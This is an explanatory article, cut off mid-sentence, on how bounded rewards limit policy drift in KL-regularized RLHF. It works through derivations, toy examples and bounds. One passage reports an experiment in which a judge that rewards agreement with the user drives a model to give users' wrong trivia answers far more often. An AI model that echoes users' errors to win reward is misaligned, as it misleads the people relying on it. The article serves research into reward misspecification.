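# How bounded rewards limit policy drift under KL-regularized optimization

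## What does KL-regularized optimization do to a language model?

KL-regularized optimization fine-tunes a language model to produce outputs that earn a higher score, while penalizing it for moving away from the model it started from. It is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a model that merely continues text into an assistant that follows requests. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. According to the current text of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use KL divergence.

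The trade-off between score and penalty has an exact one-line solution, which you can evaluate with a pocket calculator for a toy case.

### Policies, rewards and the reference policy

A language model receives a prompt x and produces a response y one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each token has a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing outputs is called a policy and usually written π. Token-by-token generation matters little for the theory, so we can treat a policy as a list, for each prompt, of possible responses and their probabilities.

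The reward r(x, y) is a number that scores a response to a prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how RLHF usually obtains it. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on high-quality examples. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which of the two they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the answers. After that they optimize the first model against the scores of the second. A popular choice for the reward model is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

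P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

When two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A gap of 2 means people prefer the higher-reward response in about 88% of comparisons, and a gap of 6 means 99.8%. Only the gap enters the formula, so a reward model that outputs 0 and 2 predicts the same choices as one that outputs 100 and 102. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding any function of the prompt to the reward therefore doesn't change the fit to the preference data.

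Developers of reasoning models often get the reward from a program that checks whether the answer is correct, rather than from people. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, notes that the objective is the same in both cases and only the source of r differs.

Finally, the reference policy, π_ref, is the model before reward optimization, normally the one produced by the first round of fine-tuning on examples.

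### The objective

Without the KL penalty, the policy that maximizes average reward would return the highest-scoring response to each prompt every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would lead to it. They concede that in translation or summarization a user may care only about the single best output, but argue that the full distribution is still worth having, for instance because it carries information about the model's uncertainty.

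The penalty prevents the collapse. For a given prompt, the KL divergence of a policy from the reference policy is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all responses and the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The objective is then to find the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where E stands for the average over responses that the policy π produces. The number β > 0 is the KL coefficient. It works as an exchange rate: a policy that moves one unit of KL further from the reference has to gain at least β in average reward to break even. In practice, Rafailov and colleagues explain, the standard approach subtracts β·log(π/π_ref) from the reward of each sampled response and hands the result to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.

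Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) because it rewards variety and keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty was also part of the task. The human labelers judged only the style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Papers define β in two opposite ways. Rafailov and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues, and Fan multiply the KL penalty by β, as in the objective above. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) multiplies it by 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty, and the paper's setting of β = 4 corresponds to a KL coefficient of 0.25. Wang and colleagues call the coefficient γ.

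### Deriving the optimal policy

The policy can choose its distribution for each prompt separately, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt and drop x from the notation. Written as a single sum, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Take −β outside the sum and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β). The reward then moves inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] ).

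This is almost a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets. The trouble is that the bracketed values do not add up to 1, so they are not a probability distribution. Call their sum Z,

Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

and divide by it to get a distribution that does add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The expression in brackets is now Z·π*(y). Since the probabilities π(y) sum to 1, log Z comes out of the sum as a constant, and what remains is

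J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique maximizer and the maximum value is β·log Z. Any other policy falls short of this maximum by β times its KL divergence from π*.

Rafailov and colleagues give this proof in an appendix. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) uses the same identity with an unusual reward, the model's own log-probability for a response. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses it with an unusual reference, the copy of the model that generated the training data, which may be several updates old. The algebra works for both choices, but it requires π to assign probability only to responses the reference policy can produce. If π_ref gives a response probability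 zero, so does π*, however high the reward.

π* is the exact optimum over all possible policies, but Fan notes that practical RLHF algorithms optimize surrogates that only approximate the objective. A trained model may therefore differ from π*.

### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight: π_ref·exp(r) | Optimal probability | π*/π_ref |
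|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| B | 0.29 | 2 | 2.14 | 0.066 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.01 | 8 | 29.81 | 0.913 | 91 |

The weights add up to Z ≈ 32.65, and dividing each weight by Z gives π*. The probability of response C rises from 1% to about 91%, while response A, previously the usual answer, becomes rare.

B is the odd case. Its reward is higher than A's and well above the reference policy's average of 0.66, and yet it loses more than three quarters of its probability. The logarithm of the formula for π* shows why:

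β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − β·log Z.

A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β·log Z, which is about 3.49 here. C's high reward raises this threshold above B's reward, so B loses probability.

The same number is the maximum value of the objective. For comparison, the reference policy has no KL penalty and scores its average reward, 0.66. A policy that always answers C gets a reward of 8 but has a penalty of log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.61, which leaves 3.39. The optimal policy keeps a little probability on A and B and scores slightly higher.

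### Only reward differences matter

Add 100 to all three rewards and the optimal policy stays where it was. Every weight grows by the factor exp(100), Z grows by the same factor, and the two cancel. The same holds for any amount f(x) that depends on the prompt alone, as Rafailov and colleagues prove: rewards r(x, y) and r(x, y) + f(x) have the same optimal policy. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z altogether:

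π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β).

In the example, the odds of C against A start at 1 to 70 and end at about 43 to 1, an increase by a factor of exp(8) ≈ 2,981. The 8 is the gap between the two rewards, and their absolute level has no effect. This is convenient because Bradley–Terry preference data do not determine that level. Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt move the policy, so limiting the spread of those rewards caps how far the probability of any response can move.

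Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence that a response is a good one, and π* is the posterior. To treat exp(r/β) as a probability, which cannot exceed 1, they assume in their proof that rewards are never positive. Any reward with a maximum can be made to satisfy this assumption by subtracting the maximum, which does not change π*. With 8 subtracted, the rewards in the example become −8, −6 and 0, the evidence terms become 0.0003, 0.0025 and 1, and Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities as before, 0.021, 0.066 and 0.913. On this reading, the penalty not only stabilizes training but also makes the optimum an updated version of the original model, with much of its fluency and variety. Korbak and colleagues call the account preliminary. It does not explain why average reward rises roughly with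 the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training, which other researchers had observed, and it gives little guidance on settings such as β.

### Policy drift

Policy drift is how far a policy has moved from the reference policy. For a single response, the likelihood ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) measures drift as the factor by which the response has become more or less likely. In the example, the ratio is 91 for C and 0.031 for A. The KL divergence measures average drift. It is the mean of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the responses that the new policy produces. For the optimal policy in the example, KL(π*‖π_ref) is about 3.95. Swapping the two policies changes the value, since KL(π_ref‖π*) is only 2.83. This is one reason why "KL distance", a common phrase among practitioners, is imprecise.

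The KL divergence of a policy can be small even when the likelihood ratio of one response is large. Suppose fine-tuning raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, while the other responses keep their proportions. The likelihood ratio of that response is 1,000, but the KL divergence of the whole policy is about 0.006, which would look like no drift on a training dashboard. This doesn't matter if the response is harmless, but KL divergence is an average over responses, so it is the wrong measure to monitor for an output that a developer wants never to appear.

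Drift matters because the reward is nearly always a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality people want. A reward model learns from comparisons between particular responses, typically samples from the reference policy or something like it, and it is least reliable on responses unlike those. Rafailov and colleagues say a main purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. For example, the reference policy gives response C only once in a hundred answers, so the training data may contain few responses like it, and its reward of 8 could easily be a mistake. The optimal policy would give response C nine times out of ten even if that reward were wrong.

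Dandapanthula and colleagues worked through a case of this kind with a real model. They gave it trivia questions after a user had voiced belief in a wrong answer, and allowed only two responses, the correct answer and the user's. The model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The same model, separately instructed to act as a judge and reward agreement with the user, supplied the proxy reward. With only two responses per question, the researchers could compute π* directly from the formula. At a KL coefficient of 0.25, the error rate rose to 37.7%. A faulty training algorithm can't explain the increase, because they did no training. But they deliberately made the judge biased, so the size of the increase doesn't predict what would happen with ordinary reward models.

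## How far can the optimal policy move when the reward is bounded?

If the rewards for a prompt span a range R, the optimal policy makes a response at most exp(R/β) times more likely than the reference policy does, and at most exp(R/β) times less likely. This limit doesn't depend on model size, response length or the pattern of rewards between the two extremes, so it is very general and often very loose.

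### The likelihood-ratio cap

Write r_max and r_min for the highest and lowest reward among the responses the reference policy can give to the prompt, so that R = r_max − r_min. Dividing the formula for π* by π_ref gives the likelihood ratio of a response:

π*(y)/π_ref(y) = exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the responses of the reference policy. An average can't fall outside the range of the values that go into it, so

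exp(r_min/β) ≤ Z ≤ exp(r_max/β).

The numerator lies between the same two limits. The fraction is therefore at most exp(r_max/β)/exp(r_min/β) and at least the inverse of that:

exp(−R/β) ≤ π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(R/β).

The likelihood-ratio cap is exp(R/β), where β is the KL coefficient. If a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then R = 1. The cap is exp(2), about 7.4, when β is 0.5, and exp(10), about 22,000, when β is 0.1. Halving β squares the cap, so a modest change in β can make the cap too large to limit the policy meaningfully.

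The log of the likelihood ratio is r(y)/β − log Z. Since Z is the same for every response to a prompt, the largest and smallest log ratios differ by exactly R/β. The likelihood ratio averages to 1 under the reference policy because the probabilities in π* sum to 1, so the largest log ratio is never negative and the smallest is never positive. Therefore, if one response's probability rises by nearly the full factor exp(R/β), no response's probability can fall by much. In the three-response example, with R = 8 and β = 1, response C has a log ratio of 4.51 and response A has one of −3.49, a difference of 8.

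### The example with rewards clipped at 3

Clipping the rewards in that example at 3 lowers C's reward from 8 to 3 and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Response | Reference probability | Clipped reward | Weight: π_ref·exp(r) | Optimal probability | π*/π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.230 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.29 | 2 | 2.14 | 0.704 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.066 | 6.6 |

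The cap falls from exp(8), about 2,981, to exp(3), about 20. C becomes 6.6 times as likely instead of 91 times. B now gains probability, whereas before it lost most of its probability. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β·log Z, which has dropped from 3.49 to 1.11, and B's reward is 2.

Clipping C's original reward of 8 reduces how often the policy gives response C from nine times in ten to about once in fifteen, whether or not that reward was accurate. This is the desired result if the 8 was a mistake, but if C really was that good, the clip prevents most of the possible improvement.

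### When is the cap tight?

C's ratio of 6.6 is well short of 20. To reach the cap, a response needs the highest reward while nearly all of the reference policy's probability sits on responses with the lowest. A reward with only two values makes this easy to see. Let a success earn R and a failure earn 0, and let p be the reference policy's success rate. Then Z = p·exp(R/β) + (1 − p), and the likelihood ratio of every successful response is

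exp(R/β)/Z = 1 / (p + (1 − p)·exp(−R/β)).

The denominator is larger than p and also larger than exp(−R/β), so the ratio stays below both 1/p and exp(R/β). The limit of 1/p is plain arithmetic, since a success rate of p can't grow more than 1/p-fold without exceeding 100%. For p = 0.01:

| R/β | Ratio on successes | exp(R/β) | 1/p | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 100 | 6.9% |
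| 10 | 99.6 | 22,026 | 100 | 99.6% |

At R/β = 2 the cap is nearly exact. At R/β = 10 it is too high by a factor of more than 200, because the policy's success rate nears 100% long before the ratio could reach the cap. The cap stops being a good estimate around R/β = log(1/p), which is 4.6 here. For failures, the ratio comes close to its lower bound of exp(−R/β) only if the reference policy already succeeds almost every time.

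The two-valued case is also the worst case for bounded rewards in general. For any response with reference probability p, the other responses have rewards of at least r_min. This puts a lower limit on Z, so the formula above gives an upper limit on the ratio. For C in the clipped example, that limit is 16.9. The actual ratio is lower because B's reward of 2 raises Z.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) uses the arithmetic limit in one of its proofs, where the log of the likelihood ratio for the highest-reward response lies between 0 and log(1/π_ref(y|x)). This is often the tighter limit for multiple-choice answers, but almost never for long texts. An essay of several hundred words may have a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less, which makes 1/π_ref so large that only exp(R/β) usefully limits the ratio.

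### What an upper bound alone can do

Some rewards have a maximum but no minimum. Upward drift still has a limit in that case. The exponential function curves upward, so the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality). Applied to Z, this gives

β·log Z ≥ r̄,

where r̄ is the average reward of the reference policy. Since the log ratio is (r(y) − β·log Z)/β, it follows that

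π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp((r_max − r̄)/β).

This formula does not include the lowest reward. If there is a lowest reward, r_min, then r̄ is at least r_min, so this limit never exceeds the cap. In the clipped example, r̄ is 0.61 and the limit is exp(2.39), or 10.9, about half the cap of 20.

Zhang shows that β·log Z equals r̄ plus β·KL(π_ref‖π*), an identity he uses to avoid computing Z during training. The one-sided limit is therefore too high by a factor of exactly exp(KL(π_ref‖π*)). In the clipped example, that divergence is 0.503, and dividing the limit of 10.9 by exp(0.503) gives C's actual ratio of 6.6.

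If rewards have no lower bound, the likelihood ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero, and a response with a very low reward almost disappears from the optimal policy. Developers often want this. But very low rewards also reduce r̄, which can make the one-sided limit too loose to be useful. If response A has a reward of −1,000, r̄ falls to about −699 and the limit becomes exp(702), while C's actual ratio is only 8.6. Counting only responses that earn at least some reward c can give a more useful limit. If the reference policy has probability q of producing such a response, then Z is at least q·exp(c/β), and no ratio exceeds exp((r_max − c)/β)/q. Here B and C together have probability 0.3 and earn at least 2, so the limit is exp(1)/0.3, or about 9.1. The policy therefore can't shift far towards the highest-reward response when the reference policy gives reasonable probability to responses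 with similar rewards. Rewards without an upper bound raise a different problem, because Z may be infinite.

### Sets of responses

Developers rarely care about one exact string. They care about a behaviour, such as revealing a password, which thousands of differently worded responses may exhibit. Let E be any set of responses. The odds of E under the optimal policy are

π*(E)/(1 − π*(E)) = [Σ over E of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)] / [Σ outside E of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)].

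Replacing every reward in the numerator by r_max and every reward in the denominator by r_min can only increase the fraction, so the odds of E grow by a factor of at most exp(R/β). This bound does not depend on the number of responses in E.

If the reference policy shows a behaviour once in a million responses, then at R/β = 10 the odds of that behaviour can rise to at most 0.022, a probability of about 2%. At R/β = 20 the odds can reach 485 to 1, a probability of 99.8%, so the cap provides no useful limit. To be sure that the behaviour stays below one in a thousand, a developer needs an R/β of no more than 6.9, the natural logarithm of the permitted thousandfold growth in odds. These figures assume the worst case, in which the reward gives the behaviour the highest score and everything else the lowest. A reward that doesn't depend on whether the behaviour occurs will usually change its probability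 far less.

The reference probability of a behaviour also varies between prompts, and a safety team is more likely to know its average rate than its rate on each prompt. The odds limit also holds for the average, provided that R is the largest range on any prompt. This is because the highest probability the limit allows, q·m/(1 − q + q·m) with m = exp(R/β), is a concave function of the reference probability q, so spreading the same average rate unevenly over prompts can only lower the average of these maximum probabilities.

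We can apply this to the trivia experiment of Dandapanthula and colleagues, where optimizing for agreement with the user raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%, about a 19-fold increase in the odds of an error. With a KL coefficient of 0.25, an increase that large requires a reward range of at least 0.25·log 19, or about 0.74, on some of the questions. If the researchers had limited the judge's reward to a range of 0.25, the error rate could not have exceeded 8%.

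Matters get worse when a model acts in several steps and its environment responds at random, as a tool or a website may. A policy controls its own actions but not the replies, and lucky replies can push the likelihood ratio of a whole episode beyond the exponential of its reward range. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) proves a weaker statement about events that still holds:

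P_ref(E) ≥ exp(−2.75·H/β) · P*(E)^(1 + 6H/β).

Here P_ref(E) and P*(E) are the probabilities of an event E under the reference policy and the optimal policy, and H is the horizon, a measure of episode length. With H/β = 1, an event with a reference probability of one in a million may rise to about 21%. For a single response with R/β = 1, the cap would keep it below three in a million. The constants are the best obtainable from this proof, and real increases may be much smaller.

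The same work includes a simple case with no finite cap. An agent repeatedly chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, each equally likely under the reference policy, until the episode stops at a random time. At β = 1 the optimal policy picks the better action 73% of the time, so each choice of that action multiplies the episode's likelihood ratio by 1.46. Twenty such choices multiply it by about 2,000, and the ratio has no upper limit because episodes have no maximum length. This is consistent with the cap, which requires the total reward of an episode to be bounded, because here only the reward of each step is bounded.

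### Average drift

The cap on the most extreme response also limits average drift. Since no log ratio exceeds R/β, their average, KL(π*‖π_ref), can't exceed it either. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) give this bound in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, where β is the inverse of the KL coefficient.

A better bound is available when R/β is small. Imagine turning up the optimization gradually through the policies

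π_s(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(s·r(y)),

where s rises from 0, the reference policy, to 1/β, the optimal policy. Two facts follow by differentiating:

- the average reward of π_s rises at the rate Var_s(r), the variance of the reward under π_s;
- KL(π_s‖π_ref) rises at the rate s·Var_s(r).

The variance of a quantity confined to a range R is at most R²/4, which it reaches by spending half its time at each end. Put R²/4 in place of the variance and add up the second rate from s = 0 to s = 1/β:

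KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ (R²/4) · (1/(2β²)) = R²/(8β²).

The bound (R/β)²/8 is tighter than R/β until R/β reaches 8, after which R/β is the tighter bound. At R/β = 1, the KL divergence is at most 0.125 for any reference policy and any rewards.

Neither formula accounts for which outputs get the high rewards, which is Phan and colleagues' objection to bounds that use only the reward range. They fixed a reference policy over eight possible outputs and tried four sets of rewards, all between 0 and 1. A range-only bound was the same for all four. The true KL divergence was small when the high rewards went to outputs that were already common, and much larger when they went to rare ones. For example, if the reference policy succeeds half the time and R/β is 12, the bound is 12, but the true KL divergence is 0.69 because the policy can at most double its success rate.

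Total variation is easier to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of responses, so a total variation of 0.1 means that no behaviour has become more or less common by over ten percentage points. The odds limit determines its maximum. A set with reference probability q can reach q·m/(1 − q + q·m), again with m = exp(R/β), and the gap between this and q is widest at q = 1/(1 + √m). There the probability rises from 1/(1 + √m) to √m/(1 + √m), and the gap is

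(√m − 1)/(√m + 1) = tanh(R/(4β)).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its argument when the argument is small and levels off at 1. A two-valued reward with that success rate attains the bound exactly, so no bound that depends only on R/β can be tighter. The bound is 0.245 at R/β = 1, 0.76 at 4 and 0.987 at 10. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) applies Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by √(KL/2), to bounded rewards. Combining this with the R²/(8β²) bound on KL gives R/(4β), which is nearly as good when R/β is small but useless beyond R/β = 4.

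The chi-squared divergence is the reference policy's average of the squared likelihood ratio, minus 1. Because it squares the ratios, it is far more sensitive than the KL divergence to a few responses that have become much more likely. Averaging the square of π*/π_ref over the reference policy is the same as averaging π*/π_ref itself over the optimal policy, and the cap limits every term of that second average. Hence

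χ²(π*‖π_ref) ≤ exp(R/β) − 1.

The true maximum is sinh²(R/(2β)), where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. For large R/β, this is about a quarter of the simpler bound, so the maximum itself grows exponentially in R/β.

This quantity matters because it measures how well data from the reference policy cover the policy researchers want to learn. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study a writing assistant that learns from users' corrections to its drafts, where heavier editing means a higher cost. In their theorem for the version that learns a cost model and then optimizes against it, the sufficient number of examples grows in proportion to the average squared likelihood ratio. Edit costs lie between 0 and c_max, so that average is at most exp(c_max/β). They didn't run this version because the theorem needs a cautious cost estimate that is impractical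 to compute.

Other theorems assume a limit on the likelihood ratio. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) discusses global coverage, the assumption that no policy has a likelihood ratio above some constant C. This requires the reference policy to give every response a probability of at least 1/C, which is unrealistic for long texts. A bounded reward limits the optimal policy's likelihood ratio to exp(R/β) without this requirement, but it doesn't limit the ratio for other policies that a learning algorithm might consider.

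### How much reward can the policy gain?

The average reward can't rise by more than R. Adding up the first of the two rates above, again with R²/4 in place of the variance, gives a second limit:

E*[r] − r̄ ≤ min(R, R²/(4β)),

where E*[r] is the average reward of the optimal policy. The second term is the smaller one when R/β is below 4. Total variation does slightly better than either, because moving a fraction t of the probability changes the average reward by at most t·R. The gain is therefore at most R·tanh(R/(4β)), which is never above R or R²/(4β).

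These are limits on the proxy reward, and they work in both directions. A developer who chooses a small R/β to prevent drift has also decided that training will achieve little. The link is exact for the optimal policy. Zhang's identity for β·log Z, together with the fact that β·log Z is also the maximum of the objective, gives

E*[r] − r̄ = β·[KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*)].

In the clipped example the two divergences are 0.493 and 0.503, and the average reward rises by 0.996, from 0.61 to 1.61. The same example shows how much room the various bounds leave at R/β = 3:

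| Measure | Bound | Value of the bound | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio | exp(R/β) | 20.1 | 6.6 |
| KL divergence | min(R/β, R²/(8β²)) | 1.125 | 0.493 |
| Total variation | tanh(R/(4β)) | 0.635 | 0.470 |
| Chi-squared divergence | exp(R/β) − 1 | 19.1 | 1.22 |
| Reward gain | min(R, R²/(4β)) | 2.25 | 0.996 |

The bounds on KL divergence, total variation and reward gain are within a factor of about two and a half of the true values. The two exponential bounds are much looser, and the chi-squared bound is the loosest, at 16 times the true value. Its sharp version, 4.5, would be less than four times the true value.

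Mroueh derives a limit on the gain that holds for every policy, not only the optimal one. If a reward never exceeds M in absolute value, the gain is at most M·√(2·KL(π‖π_ref)). Shifting the reward so that its range is centered on zero makes M equal to R/2, and the limit becomes R·√(KL/2). In experiments by Bai and colleagues (2022) and Gao and colleagues (2023), the reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF training. A bounded reward can't grow faster than that, though it could grow more slowly. Mroueh considers boundedness unrealistic because most reward models end in a linear layer whose output has no limit, and he also proves the square-root law under a weaker condition on how rare extreme rewards are.

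### The same calculation in differential privacy

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results computed from personal data. It is meant to prevent anyone from learning from the output whether a particular person's record was in the dataset. A randomized procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most exp(ε).

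One classic way to meet the standard is the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007. The task is to choose an option a that has high utility u(a), where the utilities depend on the data. Picking the best option outright could reveal a record that tipped the balance, so the mechanism picks at random, with probability proportional to

exp(ε·u(a)/(2Δ)).

Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the utility of any option. Substituting r for u and 1/β for ε/(2Δ) turns this into the formula for π* with a uniform reference policy. In *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) noticed the match and proved that, for any reference policy, a response sampled from the optimal policy is 2Δ/β-differentially private, with no noise added to the data or the algorithm.

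Their proof is similar to the proof of the cap. One record changes r(y) by at most Δ, so it changes exp(r(y)/β) by a factor of at most exp(Δ/β). Every term of Z changes by at most that factor, so Z does too. The numerator and Z may change in opposite directions, so their ratio changes by a factor of at most exp(2Δ/β). The reference probability π_ref(y) is the same for both datasets, so it cancels.

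The cap limits how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. The privacy guarantee limits how much two optimal policies can differ when their datasets differ in one record, and it depends on the reward's sensitivity instead of its range. These limits can be very different because sensitivity shrinks as data accumulate, while the range doesn't. In one setting that Zhang and colleagues study, the reward of each option is an average over N past observations, which span a range R. They calculate that the sensitivity of that average is at most 2R/(N − 1). With R/β = 10 and 1,001 observations per option, ε is 0.04. One record can then change the probability of any choice by at most about 4%, even though the optimal policy's probabilities may differ from the reference policy's by a factor of thousands.

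For RLHF, Zhang and colleagues protect the labels, the judgments of which of two responses is better. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the comparisons cover all those features well, they find that ε falls in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons. A neural network that learns its own features doesn't fit the first assumption, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out how private an actual chatbot is. The guarantee also covers only one sampled response. A hundred responses at ε = 0.04 have a combined ε of 4, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of 55. Methods that add noise during training protect the policy itself, however many responses people draw from it, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the noise reduces performance.

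### What an error in the reward can do

Replace the missing record by a mistake in the reward, and the privacy calculation becomes a statement about proxy rewards. Let r be the reward a developer would ideally use and r̂ the proxy, and suppose that the error r̂(y) − r(y) is never larger than δ in either direction. The optimal policy for the proxy is proportional to

π_ref(y)·exp(r̂(y)/β) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)·exp([r̂(y) − r(y)]/β).

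The first two factors on the right are the optimal policy for r, apart from its normalizing constant. So the policy that the proxy produces is the one that would result from taking the ideal policy as the reference and optimizing the error. Every bound in this section applies to it, with the range of the error in place of R. That range is at most 2δ, hence

exp(−2δ/β) ≤ π̂*(y)/π*(y) ≤ exp(2δ/β),

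where π̂* is the optimal policy for the proxy and π* the one for the ideal reward.

The cap is a special case of the bound exp(2δ/β), which applies to the optimal policies for two rewards that differ by at most δ. Under a constant reward, the optimal policy is π_ref itself. Any reward with range R is within R/2 of the constant halfway between its extremes, so setting δ = R/2 gives exp(R/β).

If anything is known about the error, it is better to use its range directly. Suppose C's clipped reward of 3 should have been 0, while A's and B's rewards are correct. The largest error is 3, so exp(2δ/β) allows a factor of 403. But the error runs only from 0 to 3, so its range is also 3, and the factor is at most 20.1. The ideal policy gives C with probability 0.0035, and the policy optimized for the proxy gives it with probability 0.066, which is a factor of 18.8. The bound is nearly exact here because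 the proxy reward is too high for one rare response and correct for the others.

The KL bound also applies to errors in the reward. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) need it in *PoEM* because they predict the outcome of reinforcement learning without running it. They combine models already trained on other rewards, and the combination usually reproduces the new reward only approximately. The KL divergence between the predicted and the true optimal policy is at most the squared range of the error divided by 8β². If the error is at most δ in absolute value, this is at most δ²/(2β²). For δ = 0.5, the bound is 0.125 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it rises to 12.5, and the linear bound, 2δ/β = 10, is tighter.

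The requirement on δ is strict because it covers every response the reference policy could give, including those on which nobody has checked the reward model. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) gives an alternative bound on the KL divergence between two such policies, valid in both directions, that uses the average squared error over one policy's responses instead of the worst error. This bound includes a factor that grows exponentially as the KL coefficient β falls, so it is useful only when β is fairly large. Boundedness limits the difference between the policies even when nothing is known about the proxy's accuracy. If the ideal reward and the proxy both lie in the same interval of length R, the error is at most R, and the two optimal policies differ on any response by a factor of at most exp(2R/β). This follows from applying the cap twice, once from the proxy's policy back to the reference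 and once from the reference to the ideal policy.

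## What goes wrong when the reward has no bound?

Without a bound on the reward, the likelihood ratio has no cap, and sometimes no optimal policy exists. The KL penalty fails, no matter how large β is, when people in the preference data always prefer one response to another or when extremely high rewards are not rare enough.

### A response that always wins

The Bradley–Terry model converts a win rate p into a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)). A win rate of 80% gives a gap of 1.39, 99% gives 4.60, and 100% gives an infinite gap. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the winner against the loser by exp(gap/β). As Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, an infinite gap therefore leaves the loser with probability zero, however large β is.

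An unbounded reward causes problems well before the win rate reaches 100%. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 to the reward, more than the 2.20 added by going from 50% to 90%, although few users would notice the first improvement. Questions with a single correct answer produce preferences this lopsided. *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that large reward gaps are also hard to learn because a win rate close to 100% barely changes with the reward. At a gap of 6, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the win rate shifts the estimated reward by about 0.4, a hundred times as much as at a gap of zero.

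Small datasets make the infinite gap common. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favor it with probability 51%, five with probability 33%, and ten with probability 11%. After a unanimous run, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite, although the true gap is 1.39. A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help, because a response that appears in only one comparison has a good chance of never winning.

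Azar and colleagues focus mainly on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO rearranges the formula for π* so that β·log(π/π_ref) replaces the reward, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Azar and colleagues tested it on three responses and three comparisons, in which the first response beat both others and the second beat the third. Over 18,000 training steps, the policy moved towards always giving the first response, at every β they tried.

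RLHF with a separate reward model suffers less because developers regularize the reward model or stop training it early, which keeps its outputs finite. Azar and colleagues call this underfitting of the reward model crucial. If they are right, the KL coefficient β only partly explains why ordinary RLHF policies stay near the reference policy.

### Using the win probability as the reward

They fix this by using the win probability itself instead of converting it to log-odds. A response's reward is then its average chance of beating another response drawn from a fixed distribution μ. This lies between 0 and 1, so R is at most 1 and the cap is at most exp(1/β).

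Take two responses, the first of which always wins, with a uniform reference policy and uniform opponents. A response meets itself half the time, which counts as a win probability of 1/2. The first response therefore has a reward of ½·½ + ½·1 = 3/4, and the second has ½·½ + ½·0 = 1/4. The gap is 1/2, and the optimal policy gives the first response with probability

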